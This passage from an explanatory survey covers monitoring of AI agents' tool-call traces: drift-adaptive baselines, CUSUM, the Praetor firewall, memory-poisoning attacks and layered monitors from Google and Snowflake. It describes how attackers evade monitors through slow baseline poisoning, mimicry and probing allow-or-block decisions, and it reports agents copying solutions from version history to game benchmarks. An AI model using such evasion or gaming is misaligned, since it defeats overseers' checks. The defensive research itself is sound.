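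The calculation doesn't depend on what causes the trend, so an adaptive chart will miss a tool whose responses gradually get longer, an agent whose memory slowly fills with mistakes, and a patient attacker.

Helm and colleagues prove a version of this for defecting agents. After a single lasting shift, the alarm rate returns to its false-alarm level once $w$ steps have passed, because the newest value and everything in the window have then moved by the same amount. The alarm rate also approaches that level when a defector spreads a fixed expected number of planted answers over $L$ windows. As $L$ grows, the shift within any one window shrinks towards zero, but the total displacement remains.

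The proof assumes that there are enough defecting agents, that the displacement has an upper limit, and that it grows in proportion to the number of planted answers, which means the effect of early ones can't fade. It also assumes that, without a defector, the tracked values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, which would make a moving window unnecessary. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulation doesn't meet this last assumption.

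A fixed chart fails in the opposite way, by flagging legitimate change. Suppose ordinary values are normally distributed and the reference period is long. If a legitimate change moves the average by more than $k$ standard deviations, more than half of new values cause false alarms, and the share approaches 100% as the change gets larger. Helm and colleagues call the choice between these failures a learning-security trade-off. They prove that adaptive charts can miss slow attacks and fixed charts flag legitimate change, but it is only a conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off.

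The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that uses only the tracked number. If an attacker can produce the same series of values as honest learning, no rule applied to that series can distinguish the two. A monitor with other information, such as a record of who approved a new tool, might still distinguish them. A legitimate but sudden change, such as a model update, can also set off alarms in an adaptive chart, just as a sudden attack does.

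In larger simulations with the substitute program, Helm and colleagues placed 100 slow defectors among 100,000 agents, each in contact with about 1,000 others. By the end, 57% of the honest agents had the planted phrase in memory, yet the chart raised about a third fewer alarms than in matched runs without defectors. With a smaller set of queries, a single slow defector reached every honest agent, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in groups of 1,000 or more.

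### Poisoning before AI agents

Security researchers studied this weakness long before anyone monitored AI agents. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses detectors that accept any point within a distance $r$ of the mean of earlier data, and then update the mean. An attacker can poison such a detector by repeatedly submitting points just inside this boundary, on the side nearest the intended attack. Each accepted point moves the mean slightly towards the attack, until the detector accepts the attack itself.

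How much effort this takes depends on how much the detector remembers. If it starts with $n$ points and never forgets any, $i$ poisoned points can move the mean by at most

$$r\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the baseline by $2r$ takes about 6,400 poisoned points. If the detector instead keeps its memory at a constant size $n$, for example by removing a random old point whenever it adds a new one, the expected movement after $i$ poisoned points is $ri/n$, so 2,000 points are enough. Forgetting old data lets the detector adapt to legitimate change, but it also means an attacker needs far fewer poisoned points.

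Kloft and Laskov also found that if the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the incoming data, the expected movement of the mean never exceeds $r\nu/(1-\nu)$, however long the attack lasts. With 10% of the data, the attacker can move the mean by at most $0.11r$ on average. This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting ordinary data throughout the attack. They also found that an operator can restrict the attacker by stopping the updates if too many ordinary points begin to trigger alarms.

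The limit on an attacker's share is useful for the expense assistant because an outsider who sends a few receipts affects only a few sessions. It offers less protection when agents learn from one another. In the large simulation by Helm and colleagues, defectors made up only 0.1% of the group, but honest agents stored and repeated the planted phrase, so the share of poisoned data grew far beyond what the defectors contributed themselves.

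### A frozen reference and cumulative sums

An operator can run a frozen reference beside the moving one. The moving limits respond to sudden changes, while the frozen limits measure how far the agent's behaviour has moved since someone last approved it. In the expense example, the frozen chart would raise an alarm after about 15 days, however well the moving limits had adapted. The alarm doesn't show whether the change is legitimate, so it is better used to start a review than to block the agent. The period used for the frozen reference also has to be free of attacks, because an attacker already active then would have helped define normal behaviour.

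A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) can detect small changes sooner. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the newest value exceeds the reference mean, the test computes

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa),$$

starting from zero, and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold. The allowance $\kappa$ keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Suppose $\kappa = 0.5$ and the threshold is 5. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the test takes about 10 values to raise an alarm, while a chart with $k = 3$ takes about 44. If the expense assistant's score rises by 0.01 a day, CUSUM with a fixed reference raises an alarm after about 10 days instead of 15. However, it accumulates legitimate drift just as readily.

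With a moving reference, CUSUM would still detect this trend, because the newest score stays about 1.5 standard deviations above the moving mean. The trend would have to slow to about 0.0017 a day for its average deviation to fall below the allowance, and even further to cause few extra alarms. At 0.0017 a day, a rise of 0.15 takes almost three months. Helm and colleagues note that an attacker who keeps each deviation below the allowance can still avoid detection, but that combining CUSUM with an adaptive chart may leave fewer attack schedules that avoid both.

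Slow change has proved hard to detect in tests on language models. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used CUSUM within single agent sessions, with a monitor that predicts each step from the previous ones and accumulates the prediction errors. It caught between 66% and 86% of abrupt changes of goal on four of five data sets, but none of the monitors of this kind that Dubey tested detected slow changes. When an agent drifts slowly, each step is still easy to predict from the one before.

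*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar trouble with long conversations. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only six of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In ordinary conversations, where the history accumulated, the decline began with the first turn, which left no stable period to use as a reference.

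### Starting again after a known change

When the operator knows that a model or tool has changed, they can discard the baseline and build a new one from runs of the changed agent, rather than letting the old one adapt gradually. Xie similarly argues that a detected change of regime may require operators to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them.

Dubey ran the closest test of this approach. A monitor fitted to an agent running Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.527 on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B and flagged 75% of the healthy sessions, even though the tasks, tools and inserted faults were the same. Refitting the monitor on healthy sessions from the Llama agent raised its AUROC to 0.885. Fitting takes less than two seconds, so most of the effort is in collecting enough healthy sessions.

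As in Sanna's tests, these were different models rather than two versions of the same model. Rebuilding the baseline also doesn't always help. On a smaller Qwen model, the refitted monitor reached only 0.556. In another test, a baseline built at a higher temperature still flagged 36% of healthy sessions run at that temperature.

*Recursive Governance* proposes a strict procedure for financial institutions. After a provider releases a new model version, the institution suspends the agent, discards its baseline and clears the recent data. It then runs a full set of tests, builds a new baseline and threshold from the results, and reinstates the agent only if it passes. Agents in the two riskiest tiers get no exemptions. A change to the agent's instructions also triggers the tests. The baseline in this proposal is the average embedding of the model's stated reasoning in approved runs. The monitor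 compares it with the average of the 100 most recent runs.

The proposal has not had a realistic trial. Its simulation used 17 invented agents with random vectors in place of real reasoning, and the monitor flagged all seven agents with an artificial shift and none of the other ten. The shift was large, and the simulation included neither slow drift nor a model update. The procedure also relies heavily on its tests, because if a new model behaves badly in a way they miss, the new baseline will include that behaviour as normal.

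For the riskiest agents, the monitor compares an average of 500 approved runs with an average of 100 recent ones, so the random variation between the averages is proportional to $1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012$. Estimating this variation by splitting the approved runs into two halves gives only $1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008$, which makes the threshold too strict. In the simulation, that threshold flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Drawing repeated samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs corrects this.

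A rule tied to announced changes fails when a provider changes a model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive way to detect such changes by repeatedly requesting a single token (a word or part of one) and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers over time. The study ran this check hourly on 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. It reported a change only when the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, so this method too could miss a very gradual change. New model versions usually arrive all at once, however. The check works only with providers that return these probabilities.

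Changes to tools need a similar check. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends keeping fingerprints of outside software and models, because a vendor's update can change what a tool does or how it formats its output. For the expense assistant, the operator could store each tool's description and argument format and compare them before every session. This would reveal a new argument to `send_mail`, but not a change in the mail server's behaviour that left the tool's description and argument format the same.

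### Reviewing traces before adding them

People can inspect the new traces before an operator rebuilds the baseline or gradually updates it. *Recursive Governance* requires people to review at least 10% of the runs behind each baseline, which is 50 out of 500 for the riskiest agents. If 1% of the runs are bad and the reviewer picks 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad run is about 40%. Raising that chance to 95% requires reviewing about 300 runs. Slow attacks are hard to find this way because they keep the share of bad runs low, and a reviewer may also fail to recognise a bad run. Also reviewing the runs with the highest anomaly scores would help, if the operator computes those scores with the old baseline.

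*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector that learns from reviewed alerts. It compares users' prompts, not tool calls, with short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. When a user marks an alert as false, the system reduces the weight of the description that caused it and adds the prompt to the examples of good behaviour. It accepts an update only if AUROC on a fixed set of 100 prompts rises by more than 0.005. A tamper-evident log records the changes.

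The test can stop an update that damages the detector's general performance, but it gives little protection against a targeted one. With 50 good and 50 bad prompts, there are 2,500 pairs to rank, so a gain of 0.005 means ranking only about 13 more pairs correctly. If the test set contains nothing like the attacker's behaviour, a harmful example can pass as long as other parts of the update improve the score. An operator using this approach for tool calls should keep past attacks and faults in the test set, and have a second person check any alert marked as false before its trace enters the baseline.

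## What happens when an attacker adapts to the detector?

A gradual attack can shift an adaptive baseline until the attack looks normal. Freezing the baseline prevents this, but an attacker can still modify the attack until the detector no longer flags it.

A detector computes its score from a representation $\phi(\tau)$ of the trace, such as a list of tool names or an embedding, so that $f(\tau) = g(\phi(\tau))$. Let $A = \{\tau : f(\tau) < \theta\}$ be the set of traces that the detector accepts, $H$ the set of traces that reach the attacker's goal, and $R$ the set of traces that the attacker can get the agent to produce. An attacker who knows the detector and adapts to it is certain to fail only if

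$$H \cap R \cap A = \varnothing,$$

which means that the detector accepts no harmful trace within the attacker's reach.

A detector can easily fail this condition. Trace B differs from the normal trace only in the recipient of the last mail, so a detector that reads only tool names computes the same $\phi$, and therefore the same score, for both. Any threshold that accepts ordinary expense claims also accepts trace B, regardless of the model or the amount of training data. Adding the recipient's address to the representation would separate the two traces, but the attacker can still evade detection with any trace that scores below the threshold, even if it doesn't exactly match a normal one.

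Recall on recorded attacks doesn't measure whether the condition holds. Suppose a test set contains ten kinds of attack in equal numbers, and a detector catches every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Its recall is 90%, but it drops to zero if attackers find out and switch to the tenth kind. Real detectors have such weak spots. Zavrak's network, for example, had low recall on attacks that replace only arguments.

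Wagner and Soto named this tactic mimicry in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). They modified a working exploit so that it evaded pH, a system-call detector that built on the work of Forrest and colleagues. They also pointed out that almost all such detectors ignored the arguments of system calls, and trace B goes undetected for the same reason.

In one respect, mimicry is harder through an AI agent. Wagner and Soto assumed an intruder who had taken control of the whole program undetected and could issue any system call. An attacker who plants a line in a receipt only influences a model, which may ignore the line or follow it badly, so $R$ is smaller. But an agent's benign traces vary more than a mail program's, and a detector that tolerates this variation has a larger $A$.

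### A firewall learned from benign traces

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, the only system in the audit by Abbasi and colleagues whose evaluation included adaptive attackers. Praetor is a behavioural firewall for agents that do narrow, repetitive work. It checks each tool call before the call runs and blocks any that doesn't fit a profile of benign traces.

The profile is a finite automaton, a map of states with permitted moves between them. Each state records the names of the latest tool and up to three tools before it, much like the stored windows of Hofmeyr and colleagues. The automaton permits a move only if it occurred in the benign traces. In trace A, the assistant calls send_mail straight after read_file, which it never does in a normal claim, so Praetor would block the mail. Every move in trace B is permitted, so whether Praetor blocks it depends on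 a second set of checks.

These compare the arguments of each call with the values that accompanied the same move in benign traces. For a number, Praetor accepts the observed range plus 5% at each end, so if past claims ran from 12 to 400 euros, it accepts amounts from 11.4 to 420. For an argument with a fixed set of options, it accepts only options that have already occurred. For free text, it embeds the past values, averages them into a centre $\bar{e}$, and accepts a new value whose cosine distance from the centre is at most

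$$r = \max_j D(e_j, \bar{e}) + 0.05.$$

Praetor makes an exception for arguments whose names match a list of sensitive patterns, such as names ending in `_path`, and accepts only text identical to a past value for them.

Praetor deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward moves, to keep rare behaviour out of the profile. Applied literally, this rule would delete the last state of every workflow, since nothing follows it, then the state before that, and so on until the whole workflow was gone. The program presumably handles final states separately.

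Dang wrote 200 attacks that open with three ordinary calls and then take a harmful action. All of them succeeded when each state included one earlier tool name, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Longer histories left too little benign data for each state, and the share of benign tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four names and 7.1% with five.

Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on agents. The main results cover three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), with 1,000 attempts per workflow for each of five attack families. Aegis, the comparison system, mainly inspects calls one at a time.

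| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Aegis | 12.8% |
| Praetor | 2.2% |
| Praetor and Aegis together | 0.8% |

Praetor therefore stopped about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A plain list of permitted tools would also have blocked some of these. In customer service, 42% of multi-step data theft attempts ended with a tool that wasn't in the profile. The benign traces also came from a different collection, ToolBench, so some attacks may have stood out because of their source, as some of Skynet's bad traces probably did.

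The defence was weaker for agents whose work is less predictable. Attack success rose to 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent, whose benign traces vary so much that the automaton has to permit many more moves.

In the structured setting, 2 of 100 held-out benign tasks failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed (2.0%, 95% interval 0.2% to 7.0%). Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions are under attack and the attacks resemble those in the benchmark. About 16 attacks would succeed without a firewall and probably none or one with Praetor, but Praetor would also cause about 20 legitimate tasks to fail. That trade-off may be acceptable for a database administrator's agent but irritating in an expense assistant.

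Many more benign tasks fail when the tools change. When Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24.0% of benign tasks failed under the old profile. Adding 350 sequences that people had approved reduced this to 3.8%. Dang estimates that reviewing them takes 8.75 analyst-hours, or 90 seconds per sequence, which leaves a reviewer little time to notice a harmful sequence that resembles the others.

### What adaptive attackers achieved

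In one experiment, a program attached attack steps to benign openings to make 1,000 different sequences, each leading to a sensitive tool. Only 14 matched a path the automaton permits. Dang then ran those 14 with the agent, and the argument checks stopped all of them.

All 1,000 attack sequences failed, but an adaptive attacker has no reason to use the 986 that the automaton blocks. The relevant result is that none of the other 14 got through. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 23.2%, so nearly one in four such attacks might get through.

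Other tests gave the attacker more information about the customer-service profile.

| What the attacker had | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 10% of the benign training traces | 0.0% |
| 50% of them | 0.3% |
| 90% of them | 0.8% |
| 100 allow-or-block answers per target | 1.2% |

The attacker in the last row recovered 88% of the permitted moves, including those to every high-value tool. Checking the order of tools therefore gave little protection once the attacker could observe the firewall's decisions, and Dang concludes that the argument checks provided most of the protection.

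Dang's explanation for the third row is doubtful. According to Dang, the missing 10% of traces shifts the centre of the text values by more than the radius $r$ for 85% of the text arguments, so the attacker's estimate of the centre lands outside the accepted region. But the average of any subset of past values is no further from the true centre than the most distant past value, and the check accepts everything up to slightly beyond that distance, so it would accept the attacker's estimate. The 0.8% may still be correct, but a likelier reason for it is that the harmful values were far from the centre to begin with.

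Praetor's most serious weakness was in its similarity checks. When Dang tried 500 altered argument values designed to stay close to normal ones, 18% passed. A different sentence encoder reduced this only to 16.5%, so the fault isn't specific to one model. Exact matching for every sensitive argument reduced it to 0.4%.

### Why exact checks carried the final load

A similarity check has to accept values close to past ones, or harmless variation would trigger it constantly. It therefore treats many values that nobody has used before as normal. Two addresses can also lie close together in an embedding even if they belong to different people.

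An exact check accepts only the values on its list. If the expense assistant may send mail only to addresses that appeared in benign traces, and the attacker cannot read any of those mailboxes, then the assistant cannot mail the report to the attacker in any accepted trace. $H \cap A$ is therefore empty for that one goal and tool. This holds even if the attacker knows the list, and the check does not need to estimate how unusual the trace is.

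The guarantee depends on a complete list of sensitive arguments, and Dang obtained the 0.4% by assuming that someone had compiled one perfectly. Any argument missing from the list gets only the similarity check, with its 18%. An exact check on recipients also can't stop the assistant from sharing the same file through another tool or sending the wrong document to the right manager. Exact checks work only for arguments with few possible values. A company can't list every subject line an employee might write. It can list its managers' addresses, but a new manager's address will then be blocked.

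All of Praetor's protection depends on clean training data. Dang assumes that operators record the benign traces in a closed test environment, and does not consider attackers who can influence those traces. If the traces contained even one bad address, that address would end up on the list.

### Steps that an attack cannot omit

Attackers can't change everything, because some goals require a particular step. A detector that flags every trace containing that step will catch every attack that achieves the goal, however the attacker arranges the other steps.

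*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines an attack in which a planted document leads an agent to save a malicious rule in its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent reads the rule and emails information to the address given there. If the agent can get the address only by calling a memory tool, every successful attack contains a memory call followed by an email call.

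This reasoning depends on the architecture. Leong assumes that the agent reaches its memory only through tool calls, and that a log records each call and its time. The attacker's address must be in memory and nowhere else the agent could find it. Listing the stored entries must return only their names, so that the agent needs another call to read the address.

Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks under these conditions. The attacks covered four models and 87 scenarios, including some in which the agent shared a document instead of sending mail. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to agree, so the statistical evidence is weaker than 289 independent attacks would provide. Leong had planned to show that exceptions occur in at most 10% of successful attacks. When counted by scenario, none of the eight sets of runs could show this, because the upper limits on the exception rate ranged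 from 10.4% to 35.4%. The logical argument is stronger than the count. Leong calls the result close to analytic, meaning that it nearly follows from the assumptions, and the runs mainly confirm that the test systems satisfied those assumptions.

A memory call before a harmful action can reveal an attack only if the agent retrieves memory through a tool. Some agent frameworks search the memory themselves and insert what they find into the model's prompt, without any tool call. In one comparison on GPT-4.1, a memory call preceded the harmful action in all 80 successful attacks when the agent had to use a memory tool, but in none of the 141 successful attacks when the framework supplied the text. Operators can make these retrievals visible by logging them as separate events, which existing standards for recording agent activity allow.

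The larger difficulty is that harmless sessions contain the same step. If the expense assistant keeps managers' addresses in its memory, it will look one up and then send an email for every ordinary claim. Across 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of benign sessions. If 1% of sessions are attacks, at most 3.85% of the rule's alerts are correct.

Checking whether the recipient is outside the company doesn't solve this. In Leong's test, such a check flagged all 129 legitimate business e-mails to outsiders, and requiring both an outside recipient and the memory-then-send pattern still flagged 45%. Leong once recommended the memory-then-send rule as a first filter but has withdrawn that advice, and now calls the pattern a precondition of the attack rather than evidence of malice.

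The reply therefore works only when the attack requires a step that is rare in ordinary work. In Trace B, the attack requires the assistant to read the receipt and send a mail, but the assistant does both in every normal claim. The reply works better for the theft of a private key, because the attacker's program has to read the key file and an agent checking a bibliography has no reason to open it.

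### What stored traces cannot show

Most evaluations replay recorded or synthetic traces through a detector. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) provides about 6,200 such transcripts, covering both planted instructions and users who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. A language-model monitor that judged the agent's latest action given the whole conversation reached an AUROC of 0.985 on planted instructions and 0.952 on split requests.

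Pramod and colleagues caution that good results on their benchmark are not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary. Every attack in the benchmark was finished before the monitor read it, so none of them responds to the monitor. The benchmark therefore lacks the traces that matter most for the condition $H \cap R \cap A = \varnothing$, which are those an attacker would create after studying this particular monitor. One model, Gemma 4, also wrote all the agent's new messages and simulated the tools' responses, which limits the variety even among attackers who don't adapt.

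A replay also can't show what happens after the detector intervenes. When Praetor blocks a call, it returns an error to the agent and stays in the same state, so the agent can try something else, which might be a harmless correction or a second attempt at the attack. In a stored trace, the next step is fixed, so the agent continues as if the firewall weren't there.

These limits can also make the detector look worse than it is. Abbasi and colleagues lengthened the planted responses in recorded traces and showed that many of the altered traces were in $A$, but did not show that they were in $R$. Editing stored traces can therefore overstate what an attacker can do, while replaying unedited traces can understate it.

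Repetition in stored data causes a separate problem. Leong trained a random forest that separated successful memory attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The data contained 2,520 sessions but only 22 different feature vectors, and a lookup table of those vectors performed just as well. When Leong kept some vectors out of the training data, accuracy on them was no better than always guessing the larger class. An attacker who adapts is likely to produce unfamiliar vectors like these.

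Stored traces remain useful for questions that don't depend on the attacker's response, such as timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. With at most 10% of benign traces flagged, their best-timed monitor could detect 93% of split-request attacks, but its first warning was well timed in only about half of them, even at the threshold with the best timing. Most of the badly timed warnings came too early, often while the agent was still doing preparatory work.

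Testing for adaptation requires a live agent, an attacker who can study the detector, a check on whether the attacker reached the goal, and the false-positive rate at the same settings. Even then, the result depends on the attacker's skill. Dang's two attacks on Praetor's text checks gave figures of 1.2% for completed attacks and 18% for values that only had to pass a check. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and a better attacker might exceed either.

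A similar problem can arise without an outside attacker. If developers use a detector's score to train an agent, the agent may learn to satisfy the score instead of behaving as they intended.

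## How are these detectors combined with rules, language models and people?

A detector that flags 1% of benign sessions raises about one false alert a day at a company whose agents run 100 sessions a day, and about 1,000 at a company whose agents run 100,000. An ordinary security team cannot read 1,000 traces a day carefully, so operators combine methods. Usually, a statistical detector that needs little compute scores every trace, a language model checks the traces the detector flags, and a person reviews those the language model also flags.

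### The load at each stage

Suppose agents run 100,000 sessions a day and attackers hijack 100 of them. The operator sets the first stage to flag 1% of all sessions. At that setting, it catches half of the hijacked ones. The language model then flags 90% of the hijacked sessions it reads and 5% of the benign ones.

| Stage | Sessions it receives | Hijacked sessions among them | Sessions it passes on |
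|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Language model | 1,000 | 50 | about 93 |
| Person | about 93 | 45 | |

At ten minutes per session, the last stage takes about 15 hours, or one working day for two analysts. The first stage also saves computing time. At the speeds Advani measured, Trajectory Guard could score all 100,000 sessions in under an hour on one GPU, while the fastest language model would need more than 15 hours to process them one at a time.

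With recall $r_1$ and false-positive rate $q_1$ for the first stage, $r_2$ and $q_2$ for the second, and a share $\pi$ of hijacked sessions,

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r_1}{q_1} \times \frac{r_2}{q_2}.$$

Here the ratio is about 0.95, so nearly half of the alerts that reach a person are real. But $r_2$ and $q_2$ have to be measured on sessions that the first stage flagged. These include the oddest benign sessions, on which a language model is likely to raise more false alarms than usual. Even on unfiltered benchmarks, AlignmentCheck flagged between 4% and 31% of benign traces, so 5% may be optimistic.

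The other 50 hijacked sessions are among the 99,000 that the first stage cleared, which neither the language model nor the analyst reads. Overall recall is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and even a perfect language model and analyst could raise it only to 50%. If the first stage uses only tool names, trace B is probably among the unread sessions, although a language model might well have noticed the outside address.

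The operator can check for such misses by sending the language model a random sample of unflagged sessions. A daily sample of 1,000 would double the model's workload and include a missed hijack about once every two days. Several months of sampling would give a rough estimate of the first stage's recall but catch very few attacks.

### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, has three layers. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the first layer uses statistical and lightweight machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. The second evaluates those sessions and gives a verdict and an explanation, and the third examines individual tool calls and their parameter history. The service looks for misused tools, abused privileges, failures that spread through a workflow, agents that abandon their role,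 and excessive use of resources.

In an example from Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the list, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session for the number of calls and their repetition. A language model then assesses the exchange as systematic copying and reports resource exhaustion with Critical severity and a probability of 95%. The recommended actions include limiting or blocking the tool for that user and checking authorisation for bulk access.

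Copying a catalogue takes many calls, so a detector that counts calls is well suited to catching it. Trace B has the usual number of calls, so a first layer that relied on counts would not pass it on. The verdict is also less than 95% certain, because an employee doing a stocktake might make exactly the same requests.

Google doesn't disclose which features the first layer uses, how it sets its thresholds, what share of sessions it flags or how it adapts when an agent's behaviour drifts. The documentation also gives no recall or false-positive rate for any layer, so customers can't estimate how many attacks the first layer discards.

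The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it causes no delay, but it can't stop the call it is analysing. Developers can add code that retrieves the findings and blocks later calls when severity and probability exceed chosen limits. This might interrupt the copying of a long catalogue, but in trace B the harmful call is the last one, so the report would already be gone.

Google lists every eligible agent as "monitored", but the service analyses an agent's records only after the operator enables it. The records must also include prompts and responses, so operators who aren't allowed to inspect content can't use the service.

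Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works alongside Agent Threat Detection, which monitors known kinds of malicious activity, such as connections to known bad addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors in plain language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic, Help Net Security reports.

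### What people found in 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake, a data-platform company, published a review of 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 as dangerous (3.4%), classed two as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561 (92%) were authorised engineering and security work. Even if all 28 undecided cases were dangerous, precision would be 8%. At ten minutes per session, the review would have taken about five hours for every confirmed case.

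Snowflake's detector uses a small language model to screen traces and a larger one to assess the flagged traces with additional context. It doesn't use learned trace vectors, so these figures don't measure the precision of an embedding-based detector. All the figures are the company's own, and it cautions that they don't represent accuracy in production. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many dangerous ones the detector missed.

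The false alerts came mostly from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that knowing the agent's technique and the model's confidence was no substitute for knowing who had authorised the work. Overreach poses the same problem. For the expense assistant, a reviewer would need the employee's request and a list of approved recipients as well as the trace.

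A separate trial, covering about 6,000 sessions by staff who test the company's security, suggests how much such context can help. Snowflake reports that the detector initially found risky activity for every participating user, but issued no alerts once it accounted for what the testers were permitted to do. However, a system that excused everything an authorised tester did would also have issued no alerts.

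In another trial, on about 12,000 traces from engineers, the detector flagged three people. One case was a real incident in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that looked like network mapping. Three reasoning models also reviewed every trace, including those the detector had not flagged, and people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. This is a better check for missed cases than the review of 610 sessions, although people would still not see a case that all the models overlooked.

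Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36, which a small team can handle. But without a recall figure, the low rate could mean either that the second stage filters well or that it dismisses real cases.

An error between layers can also leave a session unchecked. For example, if a language model returns an unreadable answer and the software treats it as "not flagged", the session passes as benign. Snowflake marks such errors as failures and either retries them or records them as exceptions. A monitor for 100,000 sessions a day needs similar error handling, because even a small failure rate could leave hundreds of sessions unchecked each day.

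### Embeddings that direct a person's attention

A language model may not recognise a problem that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where some agents used the `git log` command to find the correct repair in the project's history. Claude Opus 4.6 judged one of these actions to be routine investigation, and recognised the problem only after reading a report about it.

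Hodoscope is a tool for finding such behaviour without defining it first. It treats every tool call as a separate action and has a language model summarise what the agent did and why, leaving out details such as file names. It then embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. For $K$ groups of traces, such as runs by different models, it computes at each point $p$

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p),$$

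where $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions around that point. A high value marks something that one group does much more often than the others. Hodoscope gives no verdict. It highlights these regions, and a person reads a few actions from each.

Zhong and colleagues used it to compare models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of searches through the project's version history. The benchmark's designers had left this history in place, so agents could copy the original code. After the maintainers removed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the model took almost four times as long to run.

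Scores for four other models fell by about 12.5 points each. The test probably had 16 tasks, because all the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so a fall of 12.5 points would mean two tasks. Ordinary variation between runs could explain a difference that small. The case against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because reviewers also read the actions in which it copied the code.

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. On three test beds, the averages were 1, 4 and 3 actions in Hodoscope's order, and 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Hodoscope's order therefore reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23, provided the reader recognises the misbehaviour when it appears. The comparison between groups was essential only on the second test bed. Without it, the averages were 1, 62 and 4.

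Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, and it can't highlight misbehaviour that all groups share equally. It may also miss behaviour that occurs in only one run. Trace B, like other rare attacks, would be hard to detect because one misdirected e-mail forms no cluster and a summary such as "sent a report by e-mail" omits the address. Hodoscope seems better suited to detecting drift. After a model update, an operator could compare the new traces with the old ones and review each new cluster before adding it to the baseline.

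Reviewers' findings can also be added to the language model's instructions, but the effect needs testing. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and its recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have narrowed the stronger model's attention to those tricks.

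### Learned order with rules on top

TraceAegis, the detector by Liu and colleagues, combines a learned structure with a language model. It uses benign traces to assign each tool to a level, and tools that can occur in either order share a level. It then splits traces into short units that follow the levels. In the clinic example, a visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, so the order of the departments no longer matters. A language model summarises when each unit occurs, for instance that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

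TraceAegis flags a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar unit. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the learned conditions hold. Google's design sends the language model sessions that look unusual, whereas TraceAegis sends it traces whose order looks normal. The language model would therefore check Trace B, and could catch the attack if the learned condition requires a manager's address.

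TraceAegis flags a session if either of its checks does, which raises recall but also produces more false alarms than requiring both to agree. Suppose two independent checks each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If either is enough to flag a session, recall is 96% and the false-positive rate is about 4%. If both must flag it, recall is 64% and the false-positive rate is 0.04%.

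With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, Liu and colleagues report a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963 on the clinic agent, and a precision of 0.930 and a recall of 0.933 on an agent that files purchase requests. The published accuracies imply that the tests used equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces, and that the false-positive rates were about 3% for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. If 2% of traces were attacks, precision would fall to about 0.37 and 0.21, respectively.

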